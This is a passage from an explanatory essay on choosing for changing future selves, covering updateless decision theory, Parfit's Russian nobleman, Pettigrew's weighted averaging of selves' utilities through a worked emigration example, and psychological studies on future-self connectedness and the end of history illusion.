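The objector then says that the later self has the same values and wants the million too. DiGiovanni agrees, but says that the later self already knows what is in the boxes and can't make the million any more likely to be there. Finally, the objector suggests that she is choosing a policy rather than an act. DiGiovanni replies that this policy is best only from the point of view of someone who doesn't yet know what the boxes contain. Anyone who tells her to adopt that point of view is assuming that updateless decision theory is correct.

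That seems fair, but DiGiovanni also assumes that a choice should be judged by what the chooser knows when she makes it. Neither side can prove its standard to the other by pointing to who ends up richer, because they disagree about whether to compare policies or acts.

In practice they disagree less. DiGiovanni accepts that it can be good to convince oneself beforehand that updatelessness is rational. He worries that people mistake intentions for commitments. Someone may give up money to keep a commitment she never really made, since she could have decided otherwise all along.

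DiGiovanni also discusses a question from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the desert, Carlsmith would willingly set up a bomb that would blow off his arm in the city if he didn't pay, so he asks why he shouldn't just pay without the bomb. DiGiovanni answers with another story. The hitchhiker's mother, who cares about his survival as much as he does, meets him and the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that the mother burn five dollars. She has no reason to do it, and DiGiovanni thinks the rescued hitchhiker likewise has no reason to pay. But the story leaves out the driver's prediction. If the driver had rescued the son only because she predicted that his mother would burn the money, it would be less obvious that the mother should refuse.

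### When the values have changed too

The hitchhiker wants the same things in the city as he did in the desert, and only his information has changed. Ana's values change as well. An updateless Ana should follow the policy that was best before she left, but which policy that is depends on the values used to rank them. Going and returning is best by the values she had then, with a score of 8, while going and remaining is best by the values she has abroad, with a score of 9. The theory specifies which information she should set aside when she compares policies, but not which values she should use.

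Prediction changes the comparison, however. Today's Ana is in the same position as the driver, because she will go only if she predicts that she will return. Suppose her predictions are right 95 per cent of the time. If she would return, she has a 95 per cent chance of going and coming back, and a 5 per cent chance of staying at home. If she would remain there, she will probably stay at home.

| Policy for when she is abroad | By her present values | By her later values |
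|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 6 = 7.9 | 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 3 = 4.9 |
| Remain | 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 6 = 5.9 | 0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 3 = 3.3 |

Returning is now the better policy by both sets of values, though by the later ones only if her predictions are right more than 75 per cent of the time. The changed Ana therefore has much the same reason to return as the hitchhiker has to pay, and DiGiovanni would reject both on the same grounds. Her case is also weaker than the hitchhiker's. Remaining scores low mainly because of the life at home, which rates only 3, and nobody with her new values would have lived that life. If she leaves it out, she is again comparing 5 for returning with 9 for remaining.

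In Parfit's original example, a young Russian nobleman will inherit estates in several years and wants to give them to the peasants. He knows that his socialist ideals may fade, so instead of relying on his later self to comply, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. By middle age he has lost them, and he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

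Normally, the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. This may not hold when the recipient's judgement is clouded, as when a smoker begs for a cigarette after making a friend promise not to give him any. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. Parfit compares him to a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to ignore any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Parfit concludes that the wife can think herself still bound only if she believes she made her promise to someone else, the young man she married. He finds this belief understandable. It may express more of the truth, as she sees it, than saying that the two men are the same person.

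Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that Parfit can't apply the idea of successive selves selectively. Parfit takes seriously the idea that people can bind only their present selves. If the older man is a different self, it is unclear what right the young man had to sign away the older man's land. The wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, so she may no longer be bound by her earlier self's promise. And if losing his ideals was like dying, she is the young man's widow and may not be the wife whose consent the document requires.

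Parfit could answer the first point by separating the document from the promise. The law will transfer the land whatever the older man thinks, just as a will takes effect without the heirs' agreement, so the document works even if he isn't bound by anyone's word. But this explains only how the young man can take the land from his later self, not whether he is entitled to, which was Beck's question. Beck's point about the wife is harder to answer. If connectedness comes in degrees, her obligation has weakened over the years, but her husband has also kept some of his right to release her from it. Beck doesn't think anyone can say how to weigh these against each other.

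In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Viganò (2023) holds that a self whose core principles have changed may abandon an earlier self's plans, and would be inauthentic if she carried out plans she no longer shared. Viganò also holds that the earlier self has a duty to protect what any later self would need to live by her own principles, such as health and education. A young athlete may train for a professional career, for instance, but she should also get an education. By this standard, the Russian may perhaps give away his estates if he leaves himself enough to live on, but he would have no claim on his older self's loyalty.

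### Force, incentives and reasons

The Russian's document uses force, removing an option from the older man as the mast does from Ulysses. Carlsmith's bomb uses an incentive, because it leaves the option open but makes it worse. Nefsky and Tenenbaum observe that one person can settle a question for another by force, an incentive or a convincing argument, and that none of these is the same as forming an intention for oneself. Ana could try all three, and she could also form an intention.

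| Method | What Ana could do today | Must the two Anas be one agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Accept a visa that she can't renew | No |
| Incentive | Leave a deposit that she loses unless she returns | No |
| Argument | Write herself a letter about what she would miss at home | No |
| Intention | Decide to return | Yes |

For the woman abroad to come home, the deposit must be worth more to her than 4, the difference between remaining and returning by her values. If it is worth 5, losing it lowers the value of remaining from 9 to 4, which is less than the 5 she gives to returning, so she comes home. She then gets the deposit back, and today's Ana can have the life she scores at 8. A government could use the same method on a foreign student it had never met.

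An earlier decision can also influence someone as evidence. Nefsky and Tenenbaum imagine a person who decides to take up tai chi, is knocked out by a baseball, and wakes up without the intention. If she later remembers the decision but not her reasons for it, she might sign up because she trusts her earlier judgement. She would be treating her earlier self like an expert, and she could trust a friend's decision in the same way.

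Intention is the only method that requires the earlier and later selves to be one agent, because nobody can carry out another person's intention as her own. It is also the method most likely to fail Ana, since she will probably lose the intention along with the values that supported it. The woman abroad might form it again because she wanted her years before and after the move to belong to one life. Korsgaard and Rovane could then say that she had made herself one agent with the Ana who left. But she would be returning because of what she wanted after the move, and today's Ana cannot guarantee that she will want it.

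## How much weight a later self's preferences should get

Today's Ana can use a visa she can't renew, a deposit and a letter to herself to get what she wants from the woman abroad, but that doesn't mean she ought to get it. The woman abroad would have to live with the result, so perhaps her values should count too.

On one view, a later self's preferences should get no weight. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) discusses the philosopher Isaacs's claim that an agent should maximise expected utility by the beliefs and utilities she has when she chooses. Ana should then stay at home, which her current preferences favour by 6 to 4. This fits the idea that being rational means choosing good means to one's ends, since Ana doesn't yet have the ends she would have abroad.

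Strohmaier and Messerli reply that people can be in real conflict with their later selves. In their example, Luke values his working life and resents the prospect of one day preferring to go fishing, so he might save less to keep his older self at work. If only present values count, Luke is making no mistake. That position is consistent, but anyone who thinks Luke should give his older self some consideration has to reject it.

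### One set of values behind the changes

Pettigrew considers three theories on which a single set of values decides, even though a person's values seem to change.

The theory he calls the Unchanging Utility Solution holds that the change is only apparent. Someone who comes to prefer steam trains to rollercoasters, for example, may have wanted physical pleasure throughout. It is harder to say what Ana wants throughout, but a defender could answer that she always wants to get whatever she prefers at the time. Each moment of her life is then judged by the values she has at that moment, so she should remain abroad, where she will score her life at 9, rather than stay at home, where she will score it at 6.

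Pettigrew has two objections to the theory. First, his character Chinara longs to have written a novel, but knows that she will stop caring about this once the novel is finished. She will never have written it while still wanting to have done so, yet writing it surely isn't irrational. Second, the theory makes it too easy to abandon one's values. Ana would have to adopt any values she could satisfy better than her present ones, and someone willing to do that probably doesn't really value anything now.

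On a second theory, close to one that Ullmann-Margalit proposed for big decisions, people ask which preferences they would prefer to have. This works for Giang, who is serious about everything and would like to be slightly more frivolous, like his friend Gail, so he has a reason to spend more time with her. But Ana may be content with her present values now and equally content with her new ones later, in which case her preferences about preferences change too. It is also unclear why preferences about preferences should win when they conflict with ordinary ones. Someone who enjoys spy novels and wishes she enjoyed Virginia Woolf could end the conflict either by learning to like Woolf or by dropping the wish.

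The third theory holds that there is one correct utility function and that people's values are their estimates of it. Effie, who is twenty, thinks a soldier's life is equally likely to have an objective utility of 9 or 1, so she now values it at 5. If she values it more at thirty, she has changed her opinion about what is valuable. On this theory, Ana could treat her later self's 9 as she would treat testimony from someone who has lived abroad. She would ask whether living there improves people's judgement or just makes them partial to the place.

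Pettigrew accepts that there are some objective facts about value, such as that the end of the world would be worse than a scratch on his finger. But this theory requires far more of them, including facts about whether studying particle physics is better than playing in a band, and by how much. He finds that extremely implausible.

### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group. In his blog post, he describes himself as "a corporate entity, a collective, an aggregate of different selves". When one of these selves makes a decision, it should combine the values of the whole group, much as a committee might.

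Beliefs don't need the same treatment as values. Suppose someone chooses for a group. If she considers the others' beliefs but relies on her own, they may say she should have relied on theirs, but they can't call her unfair, because everyone was trying to find out the truth. They can call her unfair if she relies only on her own values, and Pettigrew thinks a person's earlier and later selves could make the same complaint.

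The rule therefore uses the chooser's present probabilities and a weighted average of utilities. For each way s that things might turn out:

U_G(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

V(act) = Σ P(s, supposing the act) × U_G(act and s)

U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities of the person's selves at successive times, and the weights α₁ to αₙ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A full description of s includes what the person values at each time, so the person's choices can affect which selves are included in the average.

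Suppose Ana gives her later self a weight of w and her present self a weight of 1 − w. If she stays home, both selves score her life at 6, so the weighted average is 6. If she goes abroad and remains there, the average is 4(1 − w) + 9w, or 4 + 5w. If she goes and returns, it is 8(1 − w) + 5w, or 8 − 3w.

| Weight on the later self | Stay at home | Go and return | Go and remain |
|---|---|---|---|
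| 0.2 | 6 | 7.4 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6.2 | 7 |

If Ana can't make sure she returns, she should go when w is above 0.4 and stay home when it is below. If she can, for instance by leaving a large enough deposit, the round trip is best when w is below 0.5 and remaining abroad is best when it is above.

Pettigrew's argument for averaging is that a group's values should distort its members' values as little as possible. Suppose Ana instead gave each life the higher of the two selves' scores, which would be 6 for staying and 9 for remaining. Plotted on a graph, this compromise lies 5 units from her present scores (6 and 4) and 3 units from her later ones (3 and 9). An average with a weight of about 0.74 on the later self gives 3.8 and 7.7, which is closer to both selves, at 4.3 units from the present scores and 1.5 from the later ones. In general, for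 any compromise that isn't a weighted average, some weighted average is closer to every self.

Another argument comes from a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Peitler and Schlag (2024) explain in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that if a group obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, and is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, its utilities must be a weighted sum of theirs. Neither argument determines the weights. Both also assume that the selves form a group with values of its own, and someone who thinks only present values matter will deny that.

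Averaging is also a problem when members of a group have different beliefs. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biopic or a political drama. Maura would score a biopic at 3 and a drama at −5, and is 75 per cent confident that it is a biopic. Noni would score them the other way round, and is 75 per cent confident that it is a drama. Each therefore expects a utility of 1 from the film, which is better than the 0 they would get by staying in. But their average utility would be −1 whichever kind of film it is.

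Pettigrew concludes that a group should combine its members' reasons before their preferences, because people can agree on what to do for conflicting reasons. But the example also shows that the result of averaging can depend on how much detail goes into describing the outcomes. Maura and Noni should go if "seeing the film" is a single outcome, but stay in if they distinguish the two kinds of film. He acknowledges that his own rule has this problem, but thinks he can solve it.

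### Whether selves share a scale

These calculations assumed that Ana's present 6 and her later 9 are on the same scale. Pettigrew measures utilities by the risks people would take. If Ana now scores her worst life at 4 and her best at 8, and thinks staying at home for sure is as good as a 50% chance of each, staying is worth 6. But the method doesn't fix the numbers at the ends of the scale, so −2, 0 and 4 would represent the later Ana's attitudes to risk just as well as 3, 5 and 9.

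With the lower numbers, remaining abroad averages 4 whatever the value of w, so Ana should never go and remain there. If we doubled the later scores instead, she should go whenever w was above one seventh. In a group whose members are the same whatever it decides, subtracting 5 from one member's scores would lower every option equally and leave the choice unchanged. But the woman with the new values belongs to Ana's group only if Ana goes. Ana therefore has to know both how large a unit is on the later scale and where its zero lies.

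Pettigrew considers several ways of matching two people's utility scales. Harsanyi proposed that someone who knows both people well could imagine being each of them and say which she would rather be. Ana would then have to imagine the woman abroad accurately, which she may be unable to do. Another rule gives everyone's worst outcome a 0 and everyone's best a 1. But if Michael keeps thinking up worse outcomes, the rule raises his utility for a lemon ice cream each time, although he doesn't value it any more than before.

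A more promising method is to look for preferences that the change doesn't affect. Emigrating may not alter how much Ana likes chocolate ice cream or lemon sorbet, and if she likes one more than the other, these two points are enough to align the scales. But it is hard to rule out that life abroad makes all her pleasures a little keener or duller. Pettigrew thinks none of the standard proposals works without changes, and he adopts a closely related one that he calls matching intervals. Ana needs the scales to share both a unit and a zero, and a method that matched only the differences between scores would settle only the unit.

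People may not remember their own utilities well either. Strohmaier and Messerli, citing Arif Ahmed's 2021 review of Pettigrew's book, doubt that someone can compare her past and present utilities if her memory of how she valued things is unreliable. A mother may remember that childbirth hurt without remembering how the pain felt. They accept that other decision theories share this problem, since those theories also rely on what people remember of past experiences.

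People may not even have stable preferences. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, describe an experiment in which a professor announced a poetry reading. Students who were first asked whether they would pay $10 to attend saw it more positively than students who were first asked whether they would attend if paid $10. If people make up some of their preferences on the spot, Ana's present scores may depend partly on how a friend phrases the question. That seems less likely for emigration than for a poetry reading, but scores as precise as 6 and 8 are still an idealisation.

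Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, objects to measuring utility with gambles. The method assumes that chances have no value of their own, so a rational person is indifferent between a gamble and a sure thing with the same expected utility. Mountaineers are a counterexample, because danger is part of what makes climbing worthwhile to them, and a safe climb would be a different experience. Similarly, a new teacher risks becoming like the jaded colleagues she now disapproves of. If she still cares about her students after ten years, part of her pride comes from having faced that risk.

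The method can't capture this, because it measures what an outcome is worth when it is certain, and making the outcome certain removes the risk. Pettigrew could reply that gambles are only a way of measuring how strongly someone wants something, and that even a good measure is sometimes wrong. He accepts that the method can fail, but Randell's point is that it fails in just the kind of decision for which Pettigrew needs it. The objection leaves the teacher without a reliable way to find out what her utilities are, though it doesn't show that they don't exist.

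### Who sets the weights

Even with a common scale, Ana has to choose w. Pettigrew thinks rationality leaves this almost entirely open, but some weights are more reasonable than others. He would give more weight to selves more closely connected to the present one, especially those who share its values. He also gives weight to past selves if the present self fairly enjoys the benefits of their sacrifices.

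The philosopher Susanne Burri argues that Pettigrew's approach gives people little guidance. In the published version of Pettigrew's book, Fernando wants to commit part of his pension to charity but knows that, once retired, he would rather commission portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew advises him to commit the money because he is more closely connected to his present self. Burri reverses the example in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022), where Fernanda wants the portraits now but will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit her money to the portraits.

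Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. Pettigrew's rule allows this, since anyone can add considerations about what is reasonable. But it would equally allow the opposite decision, so the added considerations determine the decision and the formula just records it. Burri still recommends the book, and doubts that any other work in decision theory could do much better.

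Strohmaier and Messerli worry about letting such moral considerations into a theory of rational choice at all. They ask whether someone who believes there are no moral facts would then be unable to choose rationally for her later self. They also find a gap in how Pettigrew treats the past. When someone doesn't know what she will value later, he says she should average over the selves she might become. She may also be unsure what she valued years ago, but averaging over the selves she might have been would be odd, because nobody owes anything to a past self who could have made sacrifices but didn't.

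Ana might also reasonably give less weight to a later self whose new values would vanish after a bad winter. Strohmaier and Messerli don't propose this themselves, but their account of how preferences change suggests it. They propose that people are more committed to some preferences than to others, and that this commitment determines how easily an experience can change a preference. They observe that nobody could finish a degree if every paper cut could reverse her choice of subject. Commitment differs from strength, since a friend with good taste might make someone surer that one band is better than another without making her like it any more. Ana's scores measure how strongly she prefers one life to another but not how firmly she holds those preferences.

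It also matters who applies the weights. If w only measures how much today's Ana happens to care about the woman abroad, today's Ana still decides alone, and she could set w at zero. But Pettigrew holds that each self should use an average when it decides, so Ana abroad would have to count today's values too.

If both Anas use the same weights, they rank the three lives the same way and in that respect decide as a single agent. Suppose both give today's values a weight of 0.7 and the later values 0.3. Going and returning is then worth 7.1 to both of them, and going and remaining 5.5. Today's Ana can leave without a deposit, because Ana abroad will agree that she should come back.

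But Pettigrew gives extra weight to whichever self is choosing, since nobody is closer to her than she is to herself. Suppose each Ana gives her own values a weight of 0.7 and the other's 0.3. The scores for today's Ana are unchanged, but Ana abroad scores remaining at 7.5 and returning at 5.9, so she remains. Today's Ana foresees this and stays at home, which is worth 6 to her, rather than going and remaining, which is worth 5.5. Although each Ana gives the other's values some weight, the outcome is the same as at the start.

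Someone could also exploit the difference between Ana's present and later preferences. Today's Ana would pay a small fee for a contract that forces her to return, and Ana abroad would pay another to cancel it. She would then stay abroad, which she could have done without paying either fee. Ahmed raised a similar objection to Parfit's defence of caring less about distant selves. Pettigrew answers that being open to exploitation doesn't make someone irrational, and Hedden says the same about the nobleman's two gifts.

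The economists Philipp Peitler and Karl Schlag propose axioms for combining preferences, rather than letting the chooser set the weights. One axiom is that it mustn't matter who holds which preferences. In one version of their rule, each self's worst available option gets 0 and its best gets 1, and every self has equal weight. This avoids Michael's problem because options he merely imagines don't count.

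| | Stay at home | Go and return | Go and remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's present values | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| The values she would have abroad | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Total | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1 |

The round trip wins clearly, and staying abroad comes second. But if Ana can't make herself return and so leaves out the round trip, each self gives one of the remaining two lives 1 and the other 0, so the two lives tie. Removing an option she couldn't have taken has changed how the other two compare. Another version of the rule assigns 0 and 1 to the worst and best of all possible options, including unavailable ones. This prevents such changes but requires someone to decide what counts as possible.

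Peitler and Schlag also apply their rule to a person who spreads her spending over a lifetime. They point out that someone who discounts at a constant rate is free of conflict between her selves only when she looks forward, though economists usually think she has no conflict at all. Suppose she doesn't discount, and she can eat either two slices of cake today and one tomorrow, or one today and two tomorrow. Today she is indifferent, but tomorrow, if she no longer cares about what she has already eaten, she will wish she had saved the second slice. Their rule takes tomorrow's wish into account, so under it her spending should rise as life goes on. They admit that this assumes people don't care about past consumption, and leave it to others to find out whether that is plausible.

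### Selves that exist only if she goes

Peitler and Schlag's rule requires every self on a fixed list to rate every option, so the table above includes the later Ana's low rating of staying at home. In Pettigrew's theory, that rating doesn't count, because if Ana stays, she never becomes the woman who would give it. If it did count, staying would be worth 6 − 3w instead of 6, and Ana should go and remain whenever w is above 0.25, rather than 0.4.

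It seems right to leave the opinion out, since nobody would be there to be disappointed. But this has a strange consequence. Suppose the only options are the round trip and staying, and Ana gives her later self a weight of 0.8. The round trip averages 5.6 and staying averages 6, so by this method she should stay. Yet every set of values she has or might have ranks the round trip above staying. Harsanyi's theorem relies on the principle that a group should respect its members' unanimous preferences, and that principle can fail when the decision determines who the members are. The theorem therefore can't justify using averages for a choice like Ana's.

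A created self can also be too easy to please. For example, a drug might make Ana love staring at a wall. She scores that life at 0 now and would score it at 20 after taking the drug. The weighted average is 20w, so if w is above 0.3, she should take the drug rather than stay as she is. Pettigrew can reply that she should give little weight to a self whose values are so unlike her own. This is sensible, but it also reduces the weight of any later self whose values have changed for the better, as Fernanda's would.

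Pettigrew's character Deborah shows why a later self's approval may be no guide. She has a virus, and if she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months removes that risk. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and be glad she didn't have a different one. Her later self will therefore approve of either decision. If it approves of both equally, the decision depends on her present values, which clearly favour waiting. Ana's later selves score their lives at 9 and 6, so their approval doesn't cancel out in the same way.

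Such decisions may be agonising partly because of the selves who will never exist. In earlier work with Paul, McCoy and Ullman found that most people greatly enjoy imagining life-changing choices, so imagining them can't be what hurts. They suggest that people dread closing off possible futures for good. McCoy and Ullman also note, citing Ullmann-Margalit, that people tend to put off a big decision, drift into it, or split it into smaller ones, which the same dread could explain. Ana might take a six-month contract abroad and keep renewing it until she no longer wanted to go home. She would then have become someone else without ever weighing that person's values against her own.

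### When she can't imagine the later self

The example has so far assumed that Ana knows what her later self abroad will value and how much. But Paul argues that people can't imagine some experiences beforehand, and emigrating may be one of them. Paul calls such an experience transformative if it also changes what someone cares about most. If Ana's move is transformative, she can't know her later values in advance, so she has no number to put into the formula.

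Pettigrew responds by treating this as ordinary uncertainty. Ana can ask emigrants who were once like her. If 60 per cent of them score remaining abroad at 11 and the rest at 6, she can expect a score of 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 6 = 9, and the threshold for w is still 0.4. Isaacs objects that this relies on comparing utilities between different people, which is even harder than comparing them between one person's selves.

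According to Strohmaier and Messerli, Paul has a different complaint, which is that a choice based on other people's reports isn't authentic because the chooser hasn't imagined the life for herself. Paul would instead have Ana ask whether she wants to discover what living abroad is like and who she would become. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that Ana can answer this without imagining life abroad. By Paul's own standard, then, the answer wouldn't make her choice authentic.

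Strohmaier and Messerli also report some evidence on whether imagination fails in the way Paul describes. Mathony and Messerli compared how well people predict their own happiness after transformative and ordinary experiences, and found that people get it wrong about equally often in both cases. If predicted happiness is a fair test of what Paul means by imagining a future life, transformative choices pose no special threat to decision theory, though ordinary choices may be less secure than they look. Paul could deny that it is a fair test, since someone might correctly predict that she will be happy without having any idea what that happiness will be like.

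Ignorance about one part of a decision may not matter much. In a model by Reuter and Messerli, someone deciding whether to have a child gives a weight of 0.4 to her partner's wishes, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to what being a parent is like. Her partner wants a child, and money favors neither option, so each option gets half of money's weight, 0.175. Having a child therefore scores at least 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575. Not having a child would score only 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425 even if parenthood were as bad as it could be, so she can decide without knowing what it is like. Critics including Paul suspect that people give the experience a low weight only because they can't evaluate it.

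The same reasoning applies to Ana. If she gives her later self a weight of 0.2, going and remaining beats staying only if the later score is above 14. She may know too little to choose between 7 and 11 and still be confident that the score won't be above 14. A lower weight therefore lets her decide with a less precise estimate of the later score.

### Whose autonomy

Respecting people's autonomy normally means letting them direct their own lives. Pettigrew asks whether this applies to the whole person or to each self. Suppose someone installs an app that will cut him off from social media after five minutes. He is directing his own life if autonomy belongs to the whole person, but if each self has its own claim to autonomy, he has taken away the option that a later self would have chosen. Even if selves are autonomous at a time and persons over a lifetime, we would still have to decide which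 kind of autonomy comes first when they conflict. Ana's deposit raises the same difficulty, but her later self's wishes would last for years rather than half an hour.

Governments face a version of the problem when they nudge people, for instance by listing the government's preferred option first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people affected judge afterwards that they are happy with it. Pettigrew, drawing on work by Paul and Sunstein, imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make him adopt a child. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad the government did it. The nudge passes Thaler and Sunstein's test, although it plainly violated his autonomy.

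A test that relied on his earlier judgement instead would go wrong in other cases. Many people become parents knowing that their priorities will change, and nobody thinks this makes their choice less free. Pettigrew doesn't offer a solution. The example suggests that the weight a later self deserves depends partly on how it came about. Ana abroad might be equally glad to have emigrated whether she had chosen to go or a recruiter had manipulated her into it, but her approval would seem a good reason to think that going had been right only if she had chosen it.

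## How people regard their future selves

Pettigrew argues that people should give more weight to later selves who are closely connected to them. Many people seem to do this already. In several experiments, people who expected to stay much the same were more willing to wait for money than those who expected to change.

Such experiments can fail to separate three things: feeling connected to a later self, predicting her tastes correctly, and deferring to them. Ana could do any of these without the others. She might feel that the woman abroad is herself, wrongly expect her to want to come home, and leave a deposit meant to bring her back even if she doesn't. Or she might predict the woman's wishes exactly, feel no closer to her than to a stranger, and still think it wrong to interfere.

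### Treating a later self like another person

The magazine Nautilus describes a 2008 experiment in which the psychologist Emily Pronin and her team asked students to drink a mixture of ketchup and soy sauce, telling them that the more they drank, the more science would benefit. Students who had to drink it that day agreed to two tablespoons. Students who were deciding how much they would drink next semester, or how much other students would drink, agreed to an average of half a cup, four times as much.

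Pronin concludes that people think of their future selves in the third person, as they think of others. But the students may have had different reasons for choosing the same amount for their future selves as for others. A student could discount next semester's disgust because it is far off and still think of the person who will feel it as herself.

In 2009 Hal Ersner-Hershfield, Elliott Wimmer and Brian Knutson scanned the brains of college students who were making judgements about their present selves, their future selves and other people. According to *A test of a triadic conceptualization of future self-identification*, brain activity when students thought about their future selves closely matched the activity when they thought about a stranger, though researchers dispute exactly where in the brain this happens. Students whose brains responded more similarly to their present and future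 selves also discounted later rewards less in a test one week after the scan.

The scans may not show that the students saw their future selves as other people. *On the Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Self-Processing* proposes that a region near the front of the brain responds to how much people value what they are thinking about, and that people value their present selves more than distant ones. If this explains the scans, they show that the students cared less about their future selves, which their discounting already suggested.

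### Connectedness and patience

In *Don’t stop thinking about tomorrow* (Ersner-Hershfield, Garton and colleagues, 2009), Stanford students chose from pairs of circles with varying overlap to show how similar they felt to themselves in ten years. At least a week later, 65 of them made 21 hypothetical choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one in 10 to 75 days. Those who had felt more similar to their future selves chose to wait more often, with a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among 155 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area, felt similarity also correlated with how much property and money they had, at 0.34, or 0.23 after allowing for age.

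Feeling similar to their future selves may not be what causes people to save. As the researchers point out, people who expect to be well off in ten years may find it pleasant to identify with that future person. Students' ratings of how much they cared about their future selves also didn't significantly predict their patience. If people save because connectedness makes them care, as Parfit's argument would suggest, caring should predict patience too. But the correlation was 0.21, and a sample of 65 is too small to rule out a modest link.

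Shane Frederick had already looked for a relationship between connectedness and discounting and found none. His dissertation, *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity*, includes a study meant to help quantify how much discounting a view like Parfit's might justify. Ersner-Hershfield and colleagues suggest that their circles gave people a more concrete way to express how they felt. If so, the result depends on how researchers ask the question.

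Bartels and Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, tried to change how connected people felt to their future selves. Of 141 students who were about to graduate, some read that graduation radically changes a person's core identity, and others read that identity is fixed by the end of adolescence. All of them then made choices between a gift certificate worth $120 in a week and a more valuable one in a year, knowing that they might win one of their choices. On average, students who had read about change wanted $67 extra to wait, and the others wanted $51. Which passage they read accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in patience.

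In another of their experiments, 97 students judged how easily they could think of either two or ten reasons why their identity would stay the same over the next year. Ten sounds difficult, and the students asked about ten felt less connected to their future selves. They valued $100 in a year at about $48 now, while the others valued it at about $65.

Bartels and Urminsky tested whether people who expect to change take money sooner only because they are unsure what they will want later. They offered 118 young adults gift certificates for online shops. Half had to pick the shop immediately, while the rest could leave the final choice until the certificate arrived. If uncertainty about tastes explained the effect, it should have been weaker for people who could choose later. They found no such difference, though with about 30 people in each group they could have missed a moderate one.

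They also measured how connected students felt to their future selves, without trying to change it, and tested the patience of 57 of these students three weeks later. Connectedness and patience had a correlation of 0.29, and connectedness still predicted patience after they controlled for how much each student expected her tastes to change. Feeling connected to a future self therefore seems to involve more than expecting to like the same things.

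In a further experiment with 71 adults, Bartels and Urminsky found that people who felt less connected discounted more steeply over a year. They found no sign that these people gave extra weight to the immediate present (present bias). Low connectedness might explain why someone saves little, but it doesn't explain why she plans to save and then changes her mind.

In a study by Bartels and Rips, *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice*, participants who allocated money on behalf of a third party gave more of it before an event that would change that person's identity than after it. The participants had no impulse of their own to resist, so this looks more like a judgement about who should benefit than a failure of self-control.

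These experiments were small, and the statistical evidence for many of their results was only moderate. Small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it, so the true effects may be weaker. Lu and Loeckenhoff (2024), in *Age Differences in the Temporal Patterns of Self-Continuity and Temporal Discounting*, tested a larger group of 461 Americans aged 18 to 96. People's sense of connection to their future selves and the value they placed on delayed rewards both fell steeply over short delays and more gradually over long ones. Both declines were less steep in older people. This similarity supports a link between the two, but age could affect each separately.

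### Whether people see change coming

Bartels and Urminsky make only descriptive claims, but they note that impatience due to feeling weakly connected to one's future self might be justified if people are right about how much they will change. Some evidence suggests that people underestimate this change. In Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, 887 Americans rated how much 25 characteristics change between ages 15 and 90. They thought conscientiousness changes less than self-esteem, but surveys that followed 166,971 people in four countries indicate that average conscientiousness rises by 0.48 standard deviations over those years and average self-esteem by 0.22.

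The raters were judging people in general, and they may have been wrong about which characteristics change most but right about how much people change overall. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 adults about themselves, recruiting most of them through a television programme's website. In one study, 7,519 people answered a personality questionnaire as they were now, and then answered it again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years. The researchers compared, for example, what 25-year-olds predicted with what 35-year-olds remembered, since both covered the years from 25 to 35.

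At every age, people predicted less change in themselves over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered over the past ten. The difference was fairly small for personality, with a regression coefficient of −0.14, where zero would mean no difference. The same pattern held for values and for preferences such as a favourite kind of music. The researchers called it the end of history illusion, because people seemed to think they had become who they would always be.

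The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected to the method, and *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains his objection with an example. Someone scores 50 for extraversion and expects to move 15 points over ten years, but has no idea in which direction. Her best single prediction is 50, halfway between 35 and 65, so the researchers would record that she predicted no change, although she expects to change by 15. If c is the change in her score and E stands for its expected value, the two quantities are

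|E(c)| = 0 and E(|c|) = 15

The researchers compared the change implied by people's predictions with the change implied by memories, but these are different quantities. The same problem affects yes-or-no questions. Someone who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she will have a different best friend in ten years should predict the same friend, because that is the more likely outcome. If everyone reasons like this and their estimates are accurate, nobody predicts a change and 40 per cent of them experience one.

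One of the follow-up studies avoids this objection by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", without saying in what way. They still expected less change than others remembered. But the study relied on memory, the objection Jarrett (2013) raised in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*. Memory may also explain a cultural difference. Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, asked similar questions of 76 students in Britain and 99 in Macau. The British students remembered an average change of 1.75 points on a seven-point scale and predicted 1.05. The Chinese students remembered 1.20 and predicted 1.17. The groups therefore differed mainly in how much change they remembered, not in how much they predicted.

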